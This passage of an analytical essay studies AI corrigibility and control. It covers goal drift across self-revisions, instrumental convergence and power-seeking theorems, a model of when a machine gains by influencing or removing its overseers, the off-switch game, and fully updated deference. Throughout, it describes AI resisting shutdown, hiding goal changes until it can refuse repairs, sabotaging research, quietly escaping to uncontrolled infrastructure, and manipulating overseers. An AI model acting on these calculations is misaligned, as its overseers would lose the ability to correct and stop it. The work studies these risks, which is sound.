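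He thinks AIs will most likely learn to recognize the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment. Most people can follow the argument that powerful AI might be dangerous, only a few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". If alignment turned out to be the easy part, people would probably solve it too.

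Salib's ratings assume an AI whose goals conflict with people's. For a machine that really wants to serve, early alignment would be the best case, because the machine could improve itself without limit and stay devoted. It might also have less to fear from a successor than Salib's paper-clip maker does. He allows that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a system that shared its highest priorities. A machine that wants people to be served could accept such a replacement, but for one that wants to do the serving itself, even an exact copy would be a competitor. Salib expects self-centred goals like this to be the default, since training usually rewards a system for what it does itself.

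Salib also raises objections to his own argument. An AI might settle for faster hardware, which carries less risk of changing its goal. But the factory needed to make the chips might attract attention, and much greater speed might alter the AI's priorities anyway. Rival AIs might also improve themselves out of fear of one another, as companies and countries do. Salib answers that there would be few rivals at first, and that they might be able to inspect one another's code.

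The most serious problem for his argument is that people may make the improvements themselves. People still direct AI research, so a prediction about what AI systems would choose remains untested. He suggests that AIs might sabotage the research by corrupting data or planting bugs. But a machine that did this to protect its devotion to people would already have stopped accepting their decisions.

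An AI that expects people to replace it also has less reason to wait before building its own successor. Suppose the replacement has a 5% chance of sharing the AI's goal, and the successor has a 30% chance. The successor would probably not share the goal, but it has the better chance. A machine whose goal is to serve people would have less reason to hurry, because the people building its replacement would be trying to make the replacement serve them too.

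### A hundred revisions

However careful the machine is, each revision carries some risk of losing the goal of serving humans. If every revision keeps the goal with probability p, independently of the others, the goal survives n revisions with probability pⁿ. Over 100 revisions, that probability is 0.37 if p = 0.99 and 0.90 if p = 0.999. Raising it to 0.99 would require a risk of only about 1 in 10,000 per revision. A machine that revised itself every week would make 100 revisions in under two years.

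A machine that wants to keep its goal might still go on revising itself. Suppose each revision doubles the number of requests it can meet, and a successor that loses the goal meets none. If each revision has a 99% chance of preserving the goal (p = 0.99), one more revision multiplies the expected number of requests met by 1.98. A machine that cares only about the expected total will keep revising until a revision offers a gain of about 1% or less. After a hundred doublings, the expected amount of service is enormous, but there is a 63% chance that people get none. They might well have preferred a machine that stopped after five, with a 95% chance of still having its goal. A machine that also counted the harm a hostile successor could do would stop sooner.

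Successive revisions probably won't be independent, because they will probably rely on the same method of checking. Suppose the method is equally likely to be perfect or to fail 2% of the time. The chance of keeping the goal through the first revision is still 0.99, but the chance of keeping it through a hundred rises to 0.57, because a sound method stays sound. Sharing a method can also make errors persist, since a flaw that one version fails to detect may escape the next as well.

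The risk may also change as the machine becomes more capable. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with every revision, because the machine gets better at checking, the goal has a 98% chance of surviving indefinitely. If the risk doubles instead, because each successor is harder to understand than the last, the goal's chance of survival falls below 20% after seven revisions.

Goals can also shift a little at a time. The fiftieth version judges the fifty-first by its own goal, not the original, so it has no reason to undo earlier small changes. Keeping the first version as a reference would help if later versions kept checking their goals against it.

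### While people can still repair it

People may be able to restore a lost goal while they control the machine's electricity, a possibility the calculation leaves out. If they catch and repair nine losses out of ten, a machine that loses its goal once in a hundred revisions does as well as one that loses it once in a thousand without repairs, and its goal has a 0.90 chance of lasting through a hundred revisions. Once the machine is self-sufficient and can refuse repairs, the chance of the goal lasting through the next hundred falls to 0.37. A machine whose goal had already changed would have reason to hide the change until it could refuse repairs.

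A self-sufficient serving machine would still have a reason to look after people, but it might no longer have a reason to obey them. If its only goal is to give people what they want, it may predict that a particular correction would leave them with less of it, and with its own power supply it could refuse. Like the hospital machine, it would then be looking after people without serving them. To keep accepting corrections, it would have to value people's ability to correct it as an end in itself, and that part of its goal would also have to survive every revision.

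## A machine built for some other purpose

Engineers build most machines to do a particular job, not whatever people want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. As he wrote in *Human Compatible* (2019), "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the robot has a reason to keep itself running even though nobody has given it a wish to live.

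The robot's goal is to fetch coffee, not to give its owner what she wants. If she decides halfway through the errand that she would rather have tea and reaches for the off switch, she becomes an obstacle to fetching the coffee.

### From coffee to self-defence

Suppose the robot brings back the coffee 95% of the time if nobody interferes, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. If it disables its switch before it sets out, the chance rises to 95%. Even if the café sometimes closes because of the delay, lowering that chance to 92%, the robot is still more likely to achieve its goal with the switch disabled.

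Resources help in the same way. A spare battery keeps the robot running through a long queue, and extra money lets it buy a second cup if it spills the first. The battery would be just as useful if the robot delivered letters or searched for earthquake survivors. This is the argument behind instrumental convergence, and it suggests that a capable machine will pursue survival and resources even if we don't know its goal.

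How far a machine pursues more resources depends on its goal. If one robot succeeds in fetching coffee 95% of the time, sending a second equally reliable robot would raise the chance of coffee to 99.75%, and a third would add less than a quarter of a percentage point. A machine that calculates digits of pi has no such limit, because doubling its computers always doubles the number of digits it can calculate.

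### Helpers, owners and threats

People matter to such a machine's plans in three ways. They can help it by supplying electricity and repairs. They own things it could use, such as land, copper and power stations. They can also switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for over two decades, was referring to the second when he wrote in 2008 that an AI need not hate you, because "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

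A machine built for some other purpose has a reason to serve people only until it can do without their help. It also has reasons to act against them, because they own materials it could use, such as copper, and they can switch it off. The threat of being switched off shrinks as the machine spreads, since one person with a switch can do little to a machine with data centres on five continents. But people would still own the materials, and they may be able to build another machine that can stop the first, which gives the first some reason to control what they build.

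### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the machine's situation as a set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a score, and an optimal machine takes the actions that earn the most reward. They then ask which actions would be best under most reward functions if the layout of the states stays fixed.

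Suppose a machine can either let its owner switch it off or stay on and do one of four things forever: calculate pi, play chess, grow wheat or make paper clips. If each of these five outcomes is equally likely to be the one the machine wants most, there is a four in five chance that staying on is its best choice.

The theorem doesn't depend on any particular set of scores. Five different scores, say 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the five outcomes in 120 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in 24 of these, and another outcome gets it in the other 96. The proof works by swapping scores. Whenever shutdown has the top score, swapping its score with that of chess produces another goal for which chess is best, so every goal that favours shutdown has a partner that favours staying on. At least as many goals therefore favour staying on as favour shutdown, provided that the options opened by staying on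 include a match for the one that shutdown offers.

Turner and colleagues define power as how well the machine could do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. If each outcome's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown scores 1/2 on average, while the best of four outcomes averages 4/5. In the video game Pac-Man, a ghost may be waiting on the left while thousands of futures remain open in other directions. Avoiding the ghost is best under most reward functions, including ones very different from the game's own scoring.

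The result applies to a patient machine, which cares about its average score over an unlimited future. A machine that cared only about the next step would compare just one state on each side, and would have no general tendency to prefer either. Shutdown is also less special in the theorem than it may sound. An optimal robot is unlikely to want to be off for ever for the same reason that it is unlikely to stand for ever in the exact centre of a room, which is that each is one outcome among many. But a robot in the centre of the room can still walk away, which it cannot do once it is off.

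The machines in this model act optimally and see the whole state of the world, which real machines rarely do. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold for real machines too, but they had not proved it. They also had no formal account of when a machine that seeks power would take it from others.

### Goals that nobody drew at random

Four in five is a share of possible goals, and it would be a forecast only if a machine's goal were picked at random. Developers train machines deliberately. If they succeed 95% of the time in giving a machine one of the 24 goals that favour shutdown, the chance that it ends up with one of the other 96 is only 5%. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

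The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this kind of doubt furthest. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for expecting machines to disempower humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, which no leading defence of the thesis establishes. A spare battery would help the coffee robot with most errands, but that is far from enough to show that a real robot, with the goal its makers gave it, would find it worthwhile to fight them for control of the power station.

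Gallow's doubts are more specific. His agent with randomly selected desires leans towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave it more choices later. But he found no lean towards survival, and concluded that we shouldn't think the agent more likely than not to protect its own life. A desire picked at random might be for something that the agent's survival makes less likely. He also warned against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, everyone has a reason to want it.

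One reply is that training leaves part of the goal to chance. Suppose a robot has run a thousand errands and never had an opportunity to disable its off switch. "Fetch the coffee" and "fetch the coffee unless somebody wants me to stop" would have earned it the same score on every errand, so its makers can't tell from its record which goal it has learned. According to *The Veto Variable* (Aaron Kingsley Clark, 2026), Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that a machine whose goal is one of the many that fit its training would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument was mathematical, and they did not test it on trained systems. Turner has since cautioned that reward is not what trained systems pursue, which weakens the link between his theorem and the machines people train.

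The objection means that the theorem can't be used as a prediction. But if most goals favour staying on, developers can't count on a machine to accept being switched off unless they have successfully designed it to do so.

### When power is worth the price

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that a machine adds up rewards over time. He treats each position a machine could be in as a set of lotteries it could choose from, where each lottery gives a probability to every possible outcome. One position has more power than another if it offers a wider range of lotteries. A machine that survives could produce the same result as its own destruction by doing nothing, so survival offers every lottery that destruction does and usually more. A machine with random goals is therefore more likely than not to prefer survival. If a position widens the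 range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, nearly every possible machine will prefer that position and would take some risk to reach it.

Most real choices are trade-offs, in which each position offers something the other lacks. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover every such pair and still predict what a random machine will do. Suppose there are five outcomes. In one position, the machine can rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other four equally likely. In the other, it can raise the chance of one outcome to three in seven, leaving the rest at one in seven each. The table gives the chance that each of two machines ends up with an outcome it likes.

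| Machine | Rules out one outcome | Favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: dislikes one of the five | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Hard to please: likes one of the five | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Unless we know which machine we have, we can't say which position it will seek.

Near-absolute power is different, because it lets a machine bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, and neither machine could do better than that. Tarsney thinks it would tempt most machines unless they already expected to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying. If a successful takeover scores 1 and a failed one scores 0, a machine that expects 0.9 from leaving people in charge should attempt a takeover only if it is more than 90% sure of success. The pi machine might expect only 0.001, because people would let it have so few of the world's computers, so it should try even with a one-in-five-hundred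 chance of success.

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do in a world of many rivals, where no one has a realistic chance of gaining near-absolute power and pursuing it is dangerous. A self-sufficient machine that keeps improving itself is about the clearest candidate for an agent that does have such a chance, at least if it has no equals.

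Two of his qualifications bear on people's prospects. First, a machine might have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power, and refuse to do so even when it would serve its other goals. But if we know nothing about its goals, we have no more reason to expect this dislike than a liking for power. Second, one party can have power without reducing another's. If friends ordering pizza are all so meek that they would go along with any suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings, but only because the others are all willing to give way.

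### Whether a will to live needs evolution

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that machines lack a survival instinct because they never had to evolve one. An essay for the website Human Progress develops this view. A chess program has a goal of sorts, but it doesn't resist being switched off, even when it is about to win. We assume that a machine with goals must want to survive because, until recently, the only things we knew of with goals were animals, which natural selection shaped to stay alive long enough to breed.

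The lack of a survival instinct does not answer Russell's argument, because his robot has none either. It protects itself because it has worked out that it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The chess program is harmless because it can only choose chess moves and has no information about its own power supply. Those limits would not apply to a machine that understood its power supply and could act on that knowledge.

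But the essay also makes a better argument, that a machine's goal need not extend beyond its current task. Human Progress proposes that developers tell a machine to pursue its goal only while it is running and subject to further instructions, and perhaps add a rule that resisting shutdown cuts its reward to zero. Suppose finishing an errand earns the robot 10 points and being off earns it nothing. If resisting also earns nothing, the robot has no reason to resist once somebody reaches for the switch, but no reason to comply either. It does best if nobody reaches for the switch, so it might hide a spill that would lead its owner to turn it off. Its makers would need to define "resisting" broadly enough to include that.

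The essay allows that competition could produce machines with a real drive to survive, if AI systems escaped, copied themselves and evolved. People might also build such machines on purpose. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that some operators may deliberately release self-preserving systems, for profit or because they want machines to replace humanity. Bengio and colleagues would rather have developers build a "Scientist AI", which explains the world and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals in it. The coffee argument would not apply to such a system, but the system also couldn't carry out tasks like fetching coffee.

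### A machine that is easily satisfied

A machine with a modest goal may still seek far more resources than the goal seems to require. One cup of coffee takes little to make, but a robot that wants the highest possible *probability* of getting one can always guard against some further accident. It may keep collecting batteries and backup robots to gain the last hundredth of a percent, because the goal limits how much coffee it wants but not how sure it wants to be of getting it.

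A satisficer is a machine that stops searching once it finds a plan that is good enough, say one with at least a 90% chance of getting coffee. Walking to the café already gives it a 95% chance, so it has no need to disable its off switch. Clark agrees that such a machine might never count human interference as a drawback, but he notes that some of the power-seeking results also apply to machines that don't maximise.

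Yudkowsky replies that an easily satisfied machine may build a successor that isn't. If the machine accepts any plan with a better than 90% chance of getting a cup of coffee, building a tireless maximiser and sending it out for one would qualify. Whether the machine would do this depends on how it chooses among adequate plans. If it picks the one that takes the least effort, it will walk to the café. But for a machine that routinely designs better versions of itself, the easiest way to do a hard task might be to delegate it to a more powerful system.

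The machine also has no strong reason to make its successor a satisficer, because a maximising successor would do well enough by its standards. The reverse change is much less likely, since a maximiser has reason to protect its goal and would do worse at it if it became easily satisfied. Even if only one revision in 200 turned a satisficer into a maximiser, and none turned one back, the chance of the change happening within a hundred revisions would be 39%.

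Machines designed not to mind being switched off have a similar weakness. Clark cites a proof by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong that a machine made indifferent to shutdown would not make even a small sacrifice to ensure that its successors accept shutdown too.

### What an off switch costs the machine

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark tries to work out what human override is worth to a machine, without assuming anything about its goal except that the goal takes time and doesn't require people to exist and flourish. Let X be how far the machine expects to achieve its goal if nobody ever intervenes, v the probability that somebody does, and L the average loss if they do. The machine then expects

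X − vL.

A smaller v would be better whatever the goal is. Clark concedes that this is close to true by definition. He also limits the claim to a "settled" machine, meaning one that sees no benefit in being corrected. A machine might welcome the switch if it is unsure what its goal should be, or if it is certain of its goal but makes mistakes. If people catch the pi machine's arithmetic errors, their interference is useful to it, though less so as its arithmetic improves.

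More interesting is his account of what a settled machine could do about v. It could accept the risk, or make itself so useful that people hesitate to stop it. It could influence the people in charge, or it could remove their control by force. Compared with accepting the risk, a response gains

R = qG − c − p(D − vL),

where q is the chance that it works, G the gain if it does, c the cost of trying, p the chance that it provokes people into intervening, and D the loss if they do. For removal, G is vL minus everything people were supplying.

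Clark declines to put numbers on these quantities, so these are only an illustration. Let X be 100, v 10% and L 60, so the machine's expected loss from override is 6. Influence works half the time, recovers 4, uses up 0.5 to attempt and has a 2% chance of provoking a loss of 60. Removal uses up 1 to attempt, and if it fails the machine loses everything. The machine would lose 30 if people stopped helping while it still needed them, and nothing if they stopped afterwards.

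| Response | Needs people, removal 90% sure | Self-sufficient, removal 90% sure | Self-sufficient, removal 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Influence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Removal | −32.0 | −5.0 | 4.0 |

Self-sufficiency alone doesn't make removal worthwhile here, because the machine would be taking a one-in-ten chance of losing everything to get rid of a small risk. The threat of severe punishment deters the machine only until it is nearly certain to succeed. Influence is worthwhile in all these cases. Clark points out that firms and employees similarly lobby and make themselves hard to replace, but almost never try to overthrow those above them. He also lists bypass, in which the machine quietly moves to infrastructure that nobody else controls, where the off switch would no longer stop it.

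Clark extends the argument to machines whose goal really is human welfare. Such a machine can't gain by destroying humanity, but it might gain by manipulating the few people who oversee it, whom he puts at roughly 20,000 out of 8.1 billion. If its goal adds up everyone's welfare, even completely ruining those 20,000 lives would barely lower the total. He accepts that this argument fails if the goal forbids violating the overseers' freedom, or counts having an unaccountable ruler as a loss to everyone.

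The paper deserves some caution because it is a preprint by a single author, who revised it through 45 rounds of criticism by AI models and claims no peer review. It also shows only that being overridden hinders a machine's goal, perhaps very slightly. Hardware failures and rival machines hinder every goal too. If a machine behaves so well that people almost never want to intervene, v is close to zero, and even an easy attempt at influence would set the machine back more than it helped.

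Clark also tested whether current AI models could find the argument on their own. He gave eight models, each from a different developer, only the premises: a fixed goal that takes time, a human override and no benefit from correction. Six of them concluded in most of their answers that the machine has a reason to make intervention less likely, whatever its goal. A single AI model scored the answers. The result suggests the argument is easy to find, but it is not evidence of what these models would do if somebody tried to switch them off.

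### After independence and after redesign

A machine built for some other purpose has reason to serve people while it needs their help or they could interfere with it. It loses the first reason when it becomes self-sufficient, and most of the second when people can no longer stop it. If it is prone to error, it might keep a few people for a while to check its work. Otherwise, the only useful thing people still have to offer it is their property. Unless it also cares about them, whether it leaves them enough to live on depends on how much doing so would hinder its purpose.

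Self-improvement does little to restore a self-sufficient machine's reason to serve people. A machine that depends on people has a reason to serve them whether its goal is to calculate pi or prime numbers. Once it is independent, either goal gives it a reason not to serve them, because it needs the computers and needs to stay on. A redesign could in principle make it a willing servant, but a machine that protects its goal would try to avoid that.

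Improvement can also make a machine more dangerous without changing its goal. In the illustration above, the self-sufficient machine has the same goal in the last two columns, but its chance of success rises from 90% to 99%. That increase is enough to make removing people's control its best option.

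## An assistant unsure what people want

The coffee robot resists its off switch because it is certain of its goal. Seeing its owner reach for the switch gives it no reason to doubt that coffee is worth fetching. In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy people's preferences, but which start out unsure what those are and learn about them from what people do. If someone reached for the off switch, such a machine would take this as evidence that it was about to do something they didn't want.

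### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine unsure what people want would leave its off switch alone. A robot with a plan can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human the plan and let her either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once includes any way of bypassing her, such as disabling the switch. The robot wants whatever is best for her, but only she knows what the plan is worth to her.

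Suppose a household robot finds a box of old papers and considers throwing it out. There is a 60% chance that the papers are all clutter, in which case throwing them out is worth +10 to the robot's owner, and a 40% chance that they include letters she treasures, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. Throwing the box out is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks, and she always decides correctly, it throws out the clutter and keeps the letters, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

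Asking someone who always decides correctly is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the plan. Let U be the plan's value to her. Acting is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. She allows the plan only when U is positive, so deferring is worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0. That can't be less than either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. In the example, deferring beats switching off by 6, the value of the clutter removed, and beats acting by 8, the value of the letters saved. Even a robot that is nearly sure of its plan has no reason to disable the switch, because she would stop it only when it was wrong.

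The argument depends on her decision carrying information about U. If lightning, instead of her, threw the switch half the time, waiting would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. The robot must also be unsure about U. If it knew that the papers were clutter, acting and asking would both be worth 10, so it would have no reason to prefer asking.

### A person who makes mistakes

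Now suppose the owner decides wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Asking her is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e.

This is still better than switching off unless she errs more than about 43% of the time. Above that rate, the robot switches itself off, because acting would be even worse.

Then the robot learns that she has thrown out several similar boxes and becomes 95% sure that the papers are clutter. Acting is now worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the robot stops asking if she is wrong more than about 9.5% of the time. The robot now has less to gain from her judgment, even though her judgment is no worse. The table continues the calculation for a robot that keeps learning.

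| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of asking | Highest error rate at which it still asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

Sometimes we would want the robot to stop deferring to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler doesn't understand driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

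People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by supposing that the human allows a plan worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 5, she stops a plan worth +10 about 12% of the time and allows one worth −20 less than 2% of the time. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 95% chance of being worth +10 and a 5% chance of being worth −20. Asking her is then worth 8.35 on average, slightly less than the 8.5 from acting without asking. The robot therefore doesn't ask, even though she would stop 98% of the harmful plans, because she would also stop too many good ones.

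Designers could try to keep the robot deferring by making it less confident than the evidence warrants. Suppose it should be 95% sure but they program it to be only 60% sure, and its owner errs 20% of the time. It asks her and gets 7.4 on average, when it could have got 8.5 by acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this kind of loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. A machine that can rewrite itself might also notice that its guesses are right far more often than it expected, and correct its confidence.

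### Obedience as agreement

The off-switch game takes the robot's beliefs as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that forms its beliefs from a long series of orders. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the human's preferences from her orders and then does what it thinks will suit her best. It proves that, if its model of her is correct, the best robot of the second kind does at least as well as the obedient one. The two behave identically only if she never gives a bad order.

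In simulations, a robot's obedience to a person fell as it learned, until it followed an order only when the order was the best one she could have given. By then it was no longer deferring to her in any useful sense, because it obeyed only when it would have done the same thing without the order.

Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey. A self-driving car should hand over the wheel when its owner thinks it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches it to manual by accident. For now, they want robots to err towards obedience, because a robot's model of a person will almost certainly be wrong somewhere.

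Whether the robot obeyed too much or too little depended on how its model of human preferences was wrong. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than if it had obeyed blindly. When the model left out features that people cared about, the robot obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than if it had just followed orders. For example, suppose a household robot's model covers tidiness and money but not sentiment. Each time its owner takes a letter back out of the bin, the robot counts this as her mistake and becomes less willing to accept correction. If it concludes that she errs 30% of the time, it will stop asking her when it is 95% confident in its own choice.

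Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking how many fit its model. If too many don't fit, the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders helped a robot whose model was missing features and did little harm when none were missing.

### Knowing more than the person in charge

Even someone who never makes a mistake with the information she has may lack information that the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that helps a user delete some files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

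| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2, for an overall average of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, the highest the two can achieve. So the assistant should sometimes act without her permission, even though both want the same thing and she reasons perfectly.

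Garber and colleagues proved that the machine can always defer to the human without loss if she knows everything it knows. It also has no need to defer if it already knows everything she knows. When each knows something the other doesn't, sensible attempts to make the machine defer more can backfire. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, telling the user which version she has makes the assistant ask less often, because the two can now do better by dividing the decisions differently.

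Communication can make the machine defer to a person again if it can report everything it has observed. If it can report only part, increasing that part may make it defer less. A person probably couldn't take in everything a far more capable machine had observed. She would still know some things about her own wishes that it did not, at least until it learned those too.

### The option of finding out first

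The best-known objection to Russell's proposal is that a machine would eventually learn all it could about people's preferences and then have no reason to defer. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noticed this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If it had other sources, they wrote, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide.

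Suppose the robot in the papers example is still only 60% sure and its owner errs 10% of the time. Asking her is worth 6 − 14 × 0.1 = 4.6. But the robot could disable its switch, read her old messages and work out whether she wants the papers, with only a 2% chance of getting it wrong. That is worth 6 − 14 × 0.02 = 5.72. The robot is still uncertain and still trying to do what she wants, but reading her messages is a better way to find out what that is than letting her decide.

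This would do little harm if the machine were learning the right thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a machine that is not. Its designers try to give it the goal of satisfying human preferences, but it ends up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure what the colour is, so it has a reason to consult people about that, but not about whether to make paperclips. Once they tell it that the colour is red, it has no further use for them.

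### An error the machine cannot doubt

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an ordinary programming error could have the same effect. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a plan is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it is worth either 2 or −50, and only she knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the machine believes the plan is worth 2 + 52θ.

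The faulty machine is unsure about θ, as Russell would want, and it listens to the human to learn θ. But it thinks the plan is worth 2 if θ is 0 and 54 if θ is 1, so no order she gives, even to shut down, can persuade it that the plan is bad. The error leads to a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average. Since the plan is never actually worth more than 2, building the machine is a bad bet whatever orders she gives.

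The theorem about deferring assumes that the robot's beliefs are sound. Carey argues that people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong, such as unsound beliefs, so the switch should work even if the rest of the program is faulty. If the machine in his example is hard-coded to obey shutdown orders, the human can ask for a safe alternative worth 1 and order a shutdown if the machine ignores her, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty machine can find a route to its goal that avoids the point where she could stop it, it will take it.

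Rewarding the machine for shutting down doesn't solve this. A large reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. A reward that exactly compensates it for what it would lose leaves its behaviour dependent on minor details. If avoiding the switch is slightly harder than leaving it alone, the machine leaves it alone, but if it could use the switch's parts for something else, it avoids the switch. Carey would prefer to give the machine a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, and some slight reason to keep it. He thought such a system was feasible but did not design one.

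He also doubts that a trial period would catch every error. Suppose the machine cannot tell two actions apart. During the trial, it watches the human always choose the better one and concludes that it can predict her perfectly, but once the trial ends, it always performs the worse one.

### Russell's replies

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* quotes an exchange with Yudkowsky in which Russell replied that he thought the objection misunderstood the proposal. The machine he has in mind starts with weak beliefs that allow for many possible preferences, and it gradually narrows them down. It could become certain that people want paperclips only if its designers had ruled out everything else from the start. If they had ruled out the exact truth but left in something close enough to give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had, people would probably still be far better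 off than by their own efforts.

Russell also denied that the machine can avoid the off-switch result by studying people first. Continuing to observe is an action, and people might object to it, for instance because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. If the machine isn't certain that they would approve, it has a reason to ask. Russell saw no problem with observation that is guaranteed to be harmless.

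Yudkowsky answered that the machine could stop deferring while still uncertain, once it expected that further evidence wasn't worth collecting. It can predict that it will reach that point, so it has reason to protect itself from shutdown well before then. He also thinks any rule anyone can now state for learning preferences would settle on something far from what people value. A machine with a perfect rule would do what people want, but even that machine would not let them switch it off or edit the rule.

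They also disagreed about whether anyone could build such a machine. According to the post, nobody knows how to make an AI system play these games. Russell answered that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, in which training, rather than a programmer, shapes how the system reasons. Future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program. He added that a method for finding out what people want is progress even if nobody can write down the answer. He compared it to an algorithm for square roots, which is more useful than a guess at the square root of a trillion-digit number.

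Russell's first reply answers the paperclip story well, but it is a weaker answer to Carey. If the machine misreads how people's behaviour relates to their preferences, more evidence won't help, even if it hasn't ruled out every sensible preference. An error that looks small in the code can also have large effects, as Carey's example of a wrong sign shows. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that Russell's machine is unsure *which* utility function people have, but not whether a utility function is the right way to describe what they want. The machine may be wrong about that too, because many people have conflicting wants or haven't made up their minds.

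Yudkowsky's strongest point applies even without any such mistake. Russell's machine defers because it can learn from doing so, and it can run out of things to learn.

### What the machine still needs from people

Having its own power stations and repair robots would not make the machine any surer of what people want. In the example of the papers, asking a reliable owner is worth 6 whether or not she pays the electricity bill. Uncertainty, unlike dependence on people's labour, can therefore pass the first test. If the machine stopped deferring to people, it would still have a reason to look after them, as the hospital machine does.

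Self-sufficiency makes it safer for the robot to stop deferring to its owner. Suppose that while she controls the power, there is a 20% chance that she catches the robot disabling its switch and shuts it down, an outcome worth 0. Disabling the switch and reading her messages is then worth 0.8 × 5.72, or about 4.58, slightly less than the 4.6 from asking. Once she can no longer shut it down, the same plan is worth the full 5.72, so the robot stops leaving the decision to her even though its goals haven't changed.

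On the second test, self-improvement weakens the reason to defer in several ways. A better machine can predict people more accurately, so it tolerates fewer mistakes from them. It will probably know more that they don't. It also thinks faster, so it loses more by waiting for an answer. Garber and colleagues assume that the robot loses nothing by asking, and they cite Freedman and Gleave's earlier finding that the original game's main results depend on this assumption. A robot that is 95% confident gains only 1 by asking even a perfect owner, so it won't ask if it would lose more than that by waiting.

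Improvement could also make the machine unsure about new things. It might become able to offer people lives of a thousand years without knowing whether they would want to live that long. People might not know either, so they would be likely to err on the questions where the machine most needed their help. In the example, a robot that is 60% sure of its plan and can't rely on its owner's judgment does nothing, which is at least cautious.

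In the off-switch game, the robot's goal is always to do what is best for the human, and only its beliefs about what that is change. It therefore has a reason to keep learning and to build successors that do the same, unlike the learning machine that Everitt and colleagues warned about. This makes redesign less dangerous in one respect than it is for other machines, but any revision could still introduce the sign error Carey described, and the new version would not accept a correction.

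A machine that had learned everything it could would still defer if its makers had given it another reason to. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes this approach. It uses a small set of separate utilities to guarantee that a machine accepts correction in an adapted, one-round version of the game that Garber and colleagues studied. The machine's deference would then depend on whether it keeps those utilities when it rewrites itself, rather than on its uncertainty about what people want.

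## Trade with machines that do everything better

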